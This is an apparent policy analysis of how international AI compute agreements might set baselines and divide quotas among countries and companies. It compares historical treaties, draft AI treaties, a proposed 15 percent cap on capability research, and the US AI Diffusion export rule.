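If the baseline is a single year, a party's quota depends on whether it had a good year. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Google had the largest that month, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. Musk's Colossus 1 overtook it in September with 100,000, and by June 2025 a site that Amazon built for Anthropic had reached 300,000. Moving the baseline by a few months could therefore make a large difference to a company's quota.

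A baseline year can also distort a country's share if governments interrupted trade that year. Nvidia paused its official exports to China in 2025 after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for that market. If the parties used 2025 purchases as the baseline, China would still have a lower quota decades after the pause ended.

Averaging several years is the usual remedy, but it fails if one of them is extremely abnormal. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, had planned to use average emissions in 2019 and 2020 as the baseline for its carbon-offsetting scheme. Then the pandemic grounded most aircraft, and in June 2020 ICAO switched to 2019 alone, because the average would have made airlines buy far more offsets once flying returned to normal.

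An average of a country's compute stock over several years mostly reflects the final year if the stock is growing quickly. If it grows 3.3-fold a year, for example, the last of three years makes up 72 percent of the three-year sum. Negotiators who wanted the years to count equally would have to work out each party's share for each year and then average the shares. This would help parties whose share had been shrinking.

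### Location or ownership

China appears to get a larger share under a count by location than under a count by owner. In Epoch AI's cluster data for May 2025, 15 percent of capacity was in China, about three times China's share by ownership at the end of that year. The two counts have different coverage, so location doesn't explain the whole difference.

A baseline based on ownership would also give some individual companies very large quotas. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total and more than four times the holdings of all Chinese companies together. Chinese negotiators are unlikely to accept a rule that gives one American company four times as much compute as their whole country.

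It can also be hard to say who owns a data centre. Epoch AI notes that one may belong to a joint venture or to a company that investors set up to hold that single asset, and that it assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. This is fine for research, but companies would challenge it if their quotas depended on it. Epoch AI's table lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, so both could claim the same chips. Location would be easier for inspectors to check, since a building is in only one country.

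### Chips held or chips bought

The United States would gain from a baseline of recent purchases, because its share of new compute has been rising. Its share of the chips in use would then rise gradually. If a country may buy p chips a year and each chip lasts n years, its stock eventually settles at n × p. For example, a country with a quota of 2 million chips a year and a five-year chip life would end up with 10 million chips. Once the older chips have worn out, each country's share of the stock equals its share of purchases.

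A baseline of chips held needs a rule for when a country starts to hold a chip. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running, assuming a chip takes about three months to go into operation after it is sold. The 4 million sold but not yet running are more than three times the total that Chinese companies owned. If chips count from the date of sale, a larger share goes to the party buying fastest, currently the United States.

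### Declared and hidden chips

China may have a large number of chips that it could not easily declare. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or 1.4 with cooling and other overheads. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres, it is enough to run about 1.1 million H100s, and the total computing power is higher if many of the chips are newer.

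Whether a country gains by declaring hidden chips depends on f, the fraction of its baseline that the limit permits. Suppose it has b chips on the public record and u hidden ones. If it declares them all, it may keep f × (b + u). If it hides the u chips and nobody finds them, it has f × b + u. The difference from hiding them is (1 − f) × u chips, which is a gain if the limit requires a cut (f < 1) and a loss if it allows growth (f > 1).

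If China has 1.16 million chips on the record and 660,000 hidden, Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025, a limit that halved every country's baseline would leave it with 910,000 chips if it declared them all and 1.24 million if it hid the smuggled ones. If the limit instead allowed every country to double its baseline, China could have 3.64 million by declaring them and 2.98 million by hiding them. Countries are therefore more likely to report their chips honestly if the limit leaves room to grow, but honest reports matter most under a strict limit. The United States might also refuse to count chips that reached China illegally toward its baseline, and declaring them would expose the smugglers and their buyers.

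An error in a fixed baseline also lasts longer than one in an ordinary estimate. It affects every later quota unless the parties agree to reopen the baseline, and whoever gained from the error has a reason to refuse. In a related point about export rules, AI Frontiers warns that if officials estimate China's compute only once a year, a mistake affects a whole year of chip sales and its effects persist for as long as the chips last.

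### How quickly a baseline goes out of date

World CFC use changed slowly enough that 1986 was still a sensible baseline when the freeze began three years later. The stock of AI compute has grown much faster, by an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would be 36 times the baseline after three years, and a Montreal-style freeze would require the parties to switch off 97 percent of their chips. Growth has slowed since a surge in 2023. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at that rate, it would still be nearly 16 times the baseline after three years.

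The parties could avoid this by using the old year only for the shares and setting the total separately. The shares also go out of date, though more slowly. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, while the world's grew about 11-fold, or 3.3-fold a year. A 2023 baseline would therefore give OpenAI a little under two-thirds of the share it would get from a 2025 baseline.

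Public institutions' share of compute is shrinking faster. The computing power of their clusters has grown 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for private ones, so the ratio of private to public compute rises by half each year and reaches 3.4 times its starting value after three years. If the parties still used the baseline-year shares, public laboratories might be entitled to more chips than they could afford, and companies to fewer.

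### Kyoto's base years

The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, shows what can happen when a baseline becomes outdated. It gave each industrialised country an emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012 equal to five times a set percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990. The percentage was 92 for the European Union, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia and Ukraine, and 108 for Australia. Because the percentages differed, the treaty did not preserve the old shares exactly, but a larger baseline still meant a larger allowance.

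Governments bargained over the base year as well as the percentages. In much of eastern Europe, heavy industry had begun to collapse by 1990, so emissions that year were low. The treaty let formerly communist states use earlier years. Bulgaria and Poland chose 1988, Romania chose 1989, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987. Poland had emitted roughly a fifth more in 1988 than in 1990, so its choice raised its allowance by about the same proportion.

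Other parties won changes to what the baseline included. Under one clause, Australia could add emissions from clearing forests in 1990 to its baseline, which made its limit easier to meet because land clearing had fallen since then. The 1990 baseline already suited the European Union. East German factories closed soon after reunification, and British power companies switched from coal to gas, so the Union got credit for cuts that had little to do with climate policy.

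Russia and Ukraine kept 1990 as their base year and benefited most from it. Both economies shrank severely after the Soviet Union broke up. By 1997 Russian emissions were about a third below the 1990 level, and Ukrainian emissions had fallen even further, yet the treaty allowed both countries to return to that level. By the end of 2012 they had roughly 8 billion tonnes of unused allowances between them, more than the European Union emitted in a year and a half. Critics called this surplus "hot air". Countries could trade allowances, so a buyer could use the surplus to exceed its own limit without any country making a new cut. Japan bought some of Ukraine's surplus in 2009.

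The 1990 figures also gave Russia a strong bargaining position. The treaty could not take effect until industrialised countries that had produced 55 percent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. When the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which ratified in 2004. It would have been difficult to take away Russia's surplus while asking it to ratify.

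The parties acted against such surpluses in 2012, when they agreed on terms for a second period. They decided to cancel any part of a country's new allowance above its average emissions in 2008 to 2010. For countries with a surplus, this replaced 1990 with a much more recent baseline. Russia took no target for the second period.

The same thing could happen with tradable compute quotas. If a country received a share based on 2019 and then built few data centres, it could sell its unused rights to an American cloud company. The country would gain some income, but total compute use would be higher than if the rights had stayed unused.

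### Building before the date

A recent baseline leaves less room for such surpluses, and inspectors can also check a present stock directly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which each government declares its chips, inspectors visit the data centres to count them, and cameras then monitor whether any chips leave. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in, but they could not count the chips that were running in 2023. A baseline set in a past year would therefore have to rely on records and estimates, while one set at a future date would allow a count but give everyone time to buy more chips first.

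If the agreement fixes the permitted fraction f, a party gains by buying more chips before the baseline date, because each one raises its later quota by f chips. If every party doubles its holdings first, every quota doubles too, and the limit restricts much less than intended.

If the parties instead fix the total at L, one extra chip raises party i's quota by about

(L / B) × (1 − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the party's share before it adds the chip. When L equals B, a party with three-quarters of the world's chips gains a quarter of a chip in quota for each one it adds, while a party with a tenth gains 0.9. The latecomer therefore has more to gain from each chip. The incumbent has more money and better access to suppliers, so it may still build more. If all the parties grow at the same rate, the shares end up where they started, and everyone has paid for chips that they must then switch off.

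Something close to this happened before the Washington Naval Conference, which opened on 12 November 1921 to limit the great powers' battleships. Japan had commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* less than three weeks earlier. The United States proposed scrapping *Mutsu* as unfinished, but Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it. In return, the United States completed two battleships that it had offered to scrap, and Britain gained the right to build two new ones. The long-term limits rose from the proposed 500,000 tons to 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan, which kept the ratio at 5 to 3. Japan had started building *Mutsu* years before, so the conference affected only how quickly the ship was finished.

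Chinese chemical companies offer a clearer case. The Kigali rules base China's limit on HFCs partly on its average use and output from 2020 to 2022. Companies expected the government to divide the national quota according to how much each produced in those years, so they added capacity and kept their plants running even when prices fell below the cost of production. The government banned new plants for the main HFCs from January 2022, and it handed out quotas for 2024 largely as the companies had expected. The price of HFC-32, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, more than doubled that year, which repaid the companies that had sold at a loss to build up a record.

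A rush to buy AI chips might look different, because manufacturers already sell nearly everything they can make, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI. In the first year or so, announcing a baseline date would probably change who gets the chips more than how many exist. Buyers would bid up prices, and those with long-term contracts would have an advantage. Owners would also keep old chips plugged in until inspectors had counted them. Over several years, manufacturers could add factories, and the total number of chips would rise too.

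To discourage a rush to increase catches, American fishery managers publish a "control date" before they work out a quota system and warn that catches after it may not count toward anyone's share. The Montreal Protocol's cut-off date for Soviet factories worked similarly. For compute, governments could announce at the start of talks that only chips delivered before that day will count. They would need dated delivery records, which chip makers and customs offices already have for legal sales. This wouldn't work with a rolling baseline, because every recalculation would give the parties another date to build for.

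### A phase-out and a lasting cap

For CFCs, a large baseline stopped giving a country a larger quota once the limit reached zero. Two parties' quotas differ by f(t) × (bᵢ − bⱼ), where f(t) is the permitted fraction and bᵢ and bⱼ are their baselines, so the difference falls to zero with f(t). An extra tonne in a rich country's 1986 baseline added about five tonnes to its quotas in total, one a year from mid-1989 to the end of 1993 and a quarter of a tonne in each of the next two years.

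A compute limit probably wouldn't fall to zero, since governments and companies want to keep using AI. Suppose the parties hold compute at half the baseline level. Each extra chip in the baseline then lets its owner run half a chip for as long as the agreement lasts. That adds up to five chip-years after ten years, matching the five tonnes in the CFC example, and fifteen after thirty years. If the parties later relax the limit, each extra chip in the baseline becomes worth more.

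The limit on HFCs is a useful comparison because it also stops above zero, at 15 or 20 percent of the baseline for developing countries. When governments argued about two or three baseline years in the Kigali talks, they were therefore bargaining over permanent quotas. With compute, the remaining quota would probably be much larger, and so would the benefit of a favourable baseline year.

An expiry date would limit how long a bad baseline could do harm. If a limit held each party to half its baseline for three years, for example to give researchers time for safety work, an extra chip in the baseline would allow one and a half more chip-years of compute. Parties would care less about their baselines if they believed the limit would end on time. If they expected it to be renewed with the same shares, they would bargain as if the limit were permanent.

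## How draft AI agreements divide a limit

The best-known draft AI agreements set one limit on the size of a training run for everyone, rather than giving countries quotas. A newer proposal, written for companies, limits the percentage of its compute that each company may use to make models more capable. Neither rule bases its limit on past holdings, but each would affect incumbents and latecomers very differently.

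### A single limit on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Owners must keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility.

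A fuller legal text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same limits and adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of a model after its main run.

These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the agreement would prohibit training either one today. At 40 percent of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost about $31 million. Many universities and mid-sized companies could therefore afford to train the largest new model that the agreement allows anyone to train. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the limit, which helps explain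 why the draft leaves smaller clusters unsupervised.

### Equal limits and unequal positions

An equal limit leaves the parties in equal positions only if they started roughly equal. The annotated treaty cites START, the 1991 treaty that limited the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each. The two had arsenals of similar size, so the same limit suited both. In AI, the United States has several times China's compute and better models, and MIRI's draft lets both countries keep most of what they have.

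Existing models are the clearest case, because the training limit applies only to new runs. A company could keep using a model it had trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* still restricts further work on such models, because it counts any later training as post-training, which is limited to 10^23 FLOP per run. Suppose company A trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the treaty and company B starts afterwards. A may add up to 10^23 FLOP in a further run, while B may use up to 10^24 FLOP to train a new model. A's model would still have at least 100 times as much training compute as B's.

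Without other restrictions, B could catch up through better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, B could match A's old model with 10^24 FLOP after a little over four years. But the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, so that developers can't eventually train dangerous models within the limit, and this restriction protects A's lead as well.

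The treaty text also restricts research on better chips, including their design and fabrication. An agency would classify this research as either banned or controlled, and monitor the controlled research. The text doesn't specify whether a Chinese company that tries to match an existing Nvidia chip is doing restricted research. If it is, China would have to keep making weaker chips or buy foreign ones.

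Parties could go on buying chips. Under the annotated treaty, each country has 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and give the agency a register of the chips' type, number and location, which it must update at least every 90 days. Owners keep the chips, and factories may keep making more if inspectors can track them. No article on chips caps a country's total. The United States could therefore go on running perhaps nine times as many AI workers as China, as long as it used models the agreement allows.

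The sales rules could still help China. The United States now restricts sales of AI chips to China, whereas the agency would presume that it should approve such sales between parties to the treaty. The rule wouldn't oblige the United States to permit any sale, but it would remove the agency as an obstacle. For chipmaking machines, the agency would make no such presumption and would first consider whether the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. A latecomer could therefore find it easier to buy chips than to build its own chip industry. The agency would presume that it should deny sales of both chips and machines to countries outside the treaty.

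Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would lose its lead in developing new frontier models, because American laboratories could no longer use their extra compute to train larger ones. It would keep more of its lead in existing chips and models, which would stay where they are.

A country's stock of chips would matter most if the agreement collapsed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that kept its chips could break the agreement and build dangerous AI quickly. The earlier estimates were 12.8 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.16 million held by Chinese companies. If each country could put all its chips on one training run, the United States would reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over two days and China in 25. Although no real network could join that many chips efficiently, the difference shows that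 the United States would have the advantage. Scrapping the chips would remove that advantage, but Scher and colleagues decided against it, partly so that people could keep using existing AI.

### Who can reach a higher limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) surveys eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set a limit on training, and MIRI's is the lowest. The next table adds the number of H100s a developer would need to reach each limit in 30 days, again at 40 percent of peak speed.

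| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | H100s to reach the ban in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | about 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | about 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1 million |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | about 1 million |

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, both set out limits in 2025. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a month would take roughly as many chips as all Chinese companies together held at the end of that year. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each used more chips than that. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would apply equally to every developer, as would one of 10^24, but only a handful of companies could train up to it. The incumbents would therefore keep their advantage in new models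 below the limit as well as in old ones.

The two higher proposals also limit processing speed, Miotti's to 10^19 operations a second (about 10,000 H100s at full speed) and Aguirre's to 10^20 (about 100,000). If the speed limit applies to each cluster, a cluster at Miotti's limit would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's about nine and a half months. Miotti's speed limit would then restrict large companies much more than the limit on the total does. But a company with a million H100s could still run a hundred clusters of 10,000 at once, while a company with 10,000 could run only one.

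The same is true of a limit on each training run. Under MIRI's draft, a company with a million H100s has enough compute for about a thousand runs a month at the maximum size. Each run would need approval, and the agency could refuse or delay many. But the draft sets no total for the year, so only the approval requirement stops a large company from trying many more variations than a small one.

A low limit treats latecomers better but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can't rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 10,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. Negotiators who wanted a limit they could check would therefore have a reason to raise it, but fewer latecomers could reach a higher limit.

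Caps on chip production also leave the division open, because they limit how many chips the world gets but not who receives them. Koopmanschap and Barten list such caps in two of the eight proposals, those of Al Ramiah and Scher and their colleagues. Unless somebody allocates the chips, they will go to the highest bidders, who at present are mostly American cloud companies.

### The 15 percent cap

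In November 2026, Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed a percentage limit on how AI companies use their compute. Under *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), each company would disclose how it uses its compute and have an outside auditor check the figures. Companies would then move compute away from capability research, the work that makes AI more capable. To estimate the effect, Larsen and Dean use a version that caps this research at 15 percent of a company's compute.

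The cap covers training, experiments on algorithms and data, and any AI that a company runs internally for those purposes. A project that improves both safety and capability counts toward the cap. In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies could publish a disclosure every two weeks. In each one, a company would count its chips in a common unit such as the H100-equivalent and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had counted as non-capability work.

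Larsen and Dean's example company would cut capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 19 percent, which is still above the proposed cap. The share for serving customers would rise from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for non-capability research, such as safety work, would rise from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the rest would run classifiers that check for misuse or sit idle.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that the example is close to reality. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Fifteen percent of the total would be about $1.3 billion, while research and development took at least $4.5 billion. Some of that research is safety work, so the cut in capability research would be smaller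 than the difference between those figures.

Now take two companies, one with 1,000,000 chips and one with 100,000. A 15 percent cap lets the larger one use 150,000 for capability research and the smaller one 15,000. If company i has hᵢ(t) chips at time t, its research allowance is

rᵢ(t) = 0.15 × hᵢ(t).

This is the earlier quota formula with current holdings in place of the baseline, so the cap works as a rolling baseline that the parties recalculate at every disclosure. A company keeps a larger allowance than another for as long as it holds more chips. If the larger company triples its chips over the next year and the smaller one doubles its chips, their allowances become 450,000 and 30,000. The ratio between them grows from 10:1 to 15:1, whereas a fixed baseline would have kept it at 10:1.

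In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed a related rule in *How to pace the US frontier*. Companies would spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on published safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. The AI Futures Project claims that a slowdown based on compute "would apply to all frontier companies equally", so a government couldn't use it to punish a company it disliked. An equal percentage gives some protection against favouritism, but it leaves the ten-to-one difference in research compute in place.

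The cap could even widen the gap in research chips between a large company and a young one with few customers. Suppose the smaller company had used 90,000 of its 100,000 chips for research, and the larger one 640,000 of its million. The larger company would go from having about seven times as many research chips to having ten times as many. To gain one more research chip, either company would have to buy nearly seven chips and find another use for the rest. A company with millions of paying users can rent out those other chips at a profit, but a research start-up might have to leave them idle.

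An absolute cap would have the opposite effect. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends a hard cap on a company's research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a separate limit on individual training runs. If the hard cap were 50,000 chips, both companies in the example would have to cut their research use to that level, the larger from 640,000 and the smaller from 90,000. The tax would also charge the company that did more research at a higher rate.

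### What counts toward the percentage

Since the allowance depends on a company's total compute, companies would argue about what counts toward that total. Dean and Larsen propose counting all the compute a company uses. Google DeepMind used an estimated 1.58 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, which would give it an allowance of 237,000. If regulators instead counted the roughly 5 million that Google as a whole owned, the allowance would be 750,000, and the laboratory could do about three times as much capability research.

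A laboratory could get around the cap by merging with a company that has more chips. Suppose a laboratory with 100,000 chips merged with a cloud company that used all of its 900,000 chips to serve customers. If regulators treated the merged company as a single user, its research allowance would be 150,000 chips, more than the laboratory had owned in total. Independent laboratories would then have a reason to join large companies, which would make the market more concentrated.

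Companies would also argue about the definition of capability research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety. But they would rather include harmless work by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. A company with a large allowance can tolerate such strict classification more easily.

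Even a good audit would leave errors that are large compared with a smaller company's allowance. Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent when companies try to cheat. If this means 6 percent of a company's compute, the company with a million chips could hide 60,000 research chips, four times the allowance of the company with 100,000.

### A delay of about a year

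Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for the period when AI systems do most AI research and progress becomes very fast. They think the delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's agreement or their own group's *AI 2040: Plan A*. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

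A percentage cap would give only temporary relief, because the amount of research compute it allows grows with a company's total compute. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, like the recent growth in computing power sold each quarter, it would have as much research compute as before the cut after about 19 months, though research would still be slower than without the cap. A limit measured in FLOP, or in a fixed number of chips, doesn't loosen as total compute grows.

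### Catching up and pulling ahead

A latecomer would find it easiest to catch up on new models under MIRI's limit, because training one of the maximum size takes only about 1,000 H100s. It would still be behind on old models, and the research restrictions would make that gap hard to close. Under the 15 percent cap, a latecomer may train models of any size and study any algorithm. But to match the incumbent's research compute, it has to match the incumbent's total compute, which the cap does not make easier.

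Better algorithms would not necessarily close the gap either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes two effects of reducing the compute that training needs. More developers can reach a given level of performance, and each developer can get better performance from the compute it has. Large investors may therefore reach new capabilities first even as older ones spread. A percentage cap slows this process but doesn't stop it. Under a low FLOP limit, a large investor can't use its extra compute for a bigger run, so an efficiency gain that everyone knows about would help all developers equally.

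An incumbent could also increase its lead under the percentage cap by buying chips faster than its rivals. Under MIRI's draft it could buy just as many, but it could use them only for more training runs below the limit and for running existing models. Those uses could still make it richer and give it more AI workers, but it couldn't legally use the extra chips to train a much larger new model.

The cap's effect on the balance between the United States and China depends on whether China adopts it too. At Parrack's ratio of 9 to 1, 15 percent of American compute is 1.35 times all the compute in China, so the United States as a whole could accept the cap alone and still have more compute for research than China has for everything. A single American laboratory would have less margin. At Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to 1 between leading laboratories, 15 percent of the American laboratory's compute is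 about half of the Chinese laboratory's total. If the Chinese laboratory spent 64 percent on capability research, like Larsen and Dean's example company, it would have slightly more research compute than the American one. If both countries applied the cap, the American laboratory would again have 3.5 times as much research compute.

Chinese developers would not gain the full benefit of an American slowdown, according to the AI Futures Project. Much of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that American companies discovered, so they would have less to copy if those companies slowed down. The group estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped entirely.

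### Who can change the limit

The two versions of MIRI's plan give the power to change the limits to different governments. Scher and colleagues give it to an executive council that starts with the United States and China and may add other powerful states later. They want the council to be small so that the agreement can change quickly. A change would presumably need both governments' consent, and a latecomer such as India or Brazil would have no vote until they admitted it to the council.

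*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a council of 15. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the other ten rotate among elected countries on two-year terms. In an emergency, the agency's director-general can immediately change the training limit for 30 days. The change stays in force only if the council approves it, by a simple majority if it can't reach consensus within 24 hours. With all 15 members present, eight votes are enough, and no member has a veto.

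Exceptions for particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, need ten votes, which is two-thirds of the council. Any six members can therefore block an exception, so the five permanent members need only one ally to do so. These exceptions may include training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so a country that wanted to build up its own AI industry would care a good deal about who sat on the council.

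The percentage cap requires fewer decisions about particular companies because each allowance changes automatically with the company's holdings, but somebody still has to choose the percentage. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls a constant cap "unconditional" pacing and contrasts it with rules that depend on risk assessments or model capabilities. Under conditional rules, one company might have to slow down while another did not. In its August post, the AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure capabilities and adjust the required shares, which could make even a percentage rule conditional.

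Amodei wants the government to have more discretion. As Lifland (2026) describes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk and make companies wait before using a much more capable new model for AI research. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

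A waiting period delays each company's use of its own new model by the same number of days, so the leader still uses a better model than its rivals do. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also consider a freeze, which bars companies from doing AI research with any model above a fixed level of capability. That would bring the leader down to a level that latecomers could eventually reach. They judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine caps with such rules. An agency that could set the level of a freeze would greatly influence which companies caught up and when.

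## United States export caps as quotas set by country

In January 2025 the United States set quotas on AI chip exports to most other countries without asking for their consent, whereas MIRI's agreement would bind only governments that signed it. The United States withdrew the rule four months later, before exporters had to comply, but no other government has come as close to setting a compute quota for each country. A second American rule, from January 2026, ties China's purchases of certain chips to the amount that American customers have bought.

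The first rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The Bureau is the US Commerce Department's export control office. The rule required an American licence or an exemption to send an advanced AI chip to any country. It also covered foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including the processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

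### Three tiers of countries

The rule sorted countries into three groups, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) and other commentaries called tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 others: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based in the top tier could generally buy chips for use there without a licence, and no national cap applied.

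The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. The Bureau would continue to refuse their applications by default, so their quota was close to zero.

Every other country was in the middle tier and had a numerical cap. These included Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, India, Israel, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier, so the Diffusion rule treated countries within the same single market differently. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had let the European Community meet its consumption limits as a single unit.

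### The cap in chips

From 2025 to 2027, the United States could license exports of chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million to each middle-tier country. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the cap as equivalent to 50,000 advanced GPUs.

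The cap limited the stock of chips over the whole three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 could buy no more until 2028, except to replace chips that had failed or left the country. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count toward the cap, according to the regulatory text archived in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Countries could keep the chips they had, but a country with many got no larger quota than a country with none, so the cap was a uniform threshold within the middle tier rather than a case of grandfathering.

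A uniform cap favors small countries most. India, with about 1.4 billion people, would have had one new chip for every 28,000 people, and Luxembourg one for every 13. The cap was also fixed for three years while the industry grew. Fifty thousand H100s are about 0.3 percent of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year for two years, they would make up less than 0.05 percent of it.

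The Bureau claimed that the cap would let these countries develop any model "short of the frontier". The limit was fairly generous at first. At 40 percent of peak speed, one cluster of 50,000 H100s would take about 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the same rule began to restrict exports of a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). But a country would have needed to put its whole quota into one project, and by 2027 the largest clusters would have been several times bigger.

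### Ways to raise the cap

A government could double its country's cap by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House said these arrangements aligned a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy.

A company that met the Bureau's security conditions could also get its own quota by becoming a "validated end user" in a particular country. These quotas rose every quarter until 2027. The Bureau set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. The next table converts the limits into numbers of H100s, using the chip's TPP.

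| Limit in a middle-tier country | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Validated company, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Validated company, first quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Validated company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

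According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a validated company's chips did not count against the country's cap. A country could have several such companies, so it might legally have hosted a million or more chips in 2027 under a nominal cap of 50,000.

The conditions gave the United States a good deal of influence over which companies reached that level. An applicant had to show that it had no ties to the military or intelligence services of embargoed countries and did not depend on advanced Chinese chips or certain Chinese network equipment. Its government also had to have an arrangement with the United States, and the company could lose its status if either government ended that arrangement. Even a validated company needed the Bureau's permission to train a closed model using more than 10^26 operations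 in a country outside the top tier.

### Half at home

Companies based in the top tier could apply for a broader status that let them build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. Companies with this status had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

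Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It could have placed 350,000 of them in Portugal, seven times Portugal's basic cap, and up to 1.25 million across the middle tier, but it would have had to keep at least 2.5 million in the United States. Portugal could then have hosted a large amount of compute, but an American company would have owned most of it and decided who could use it.

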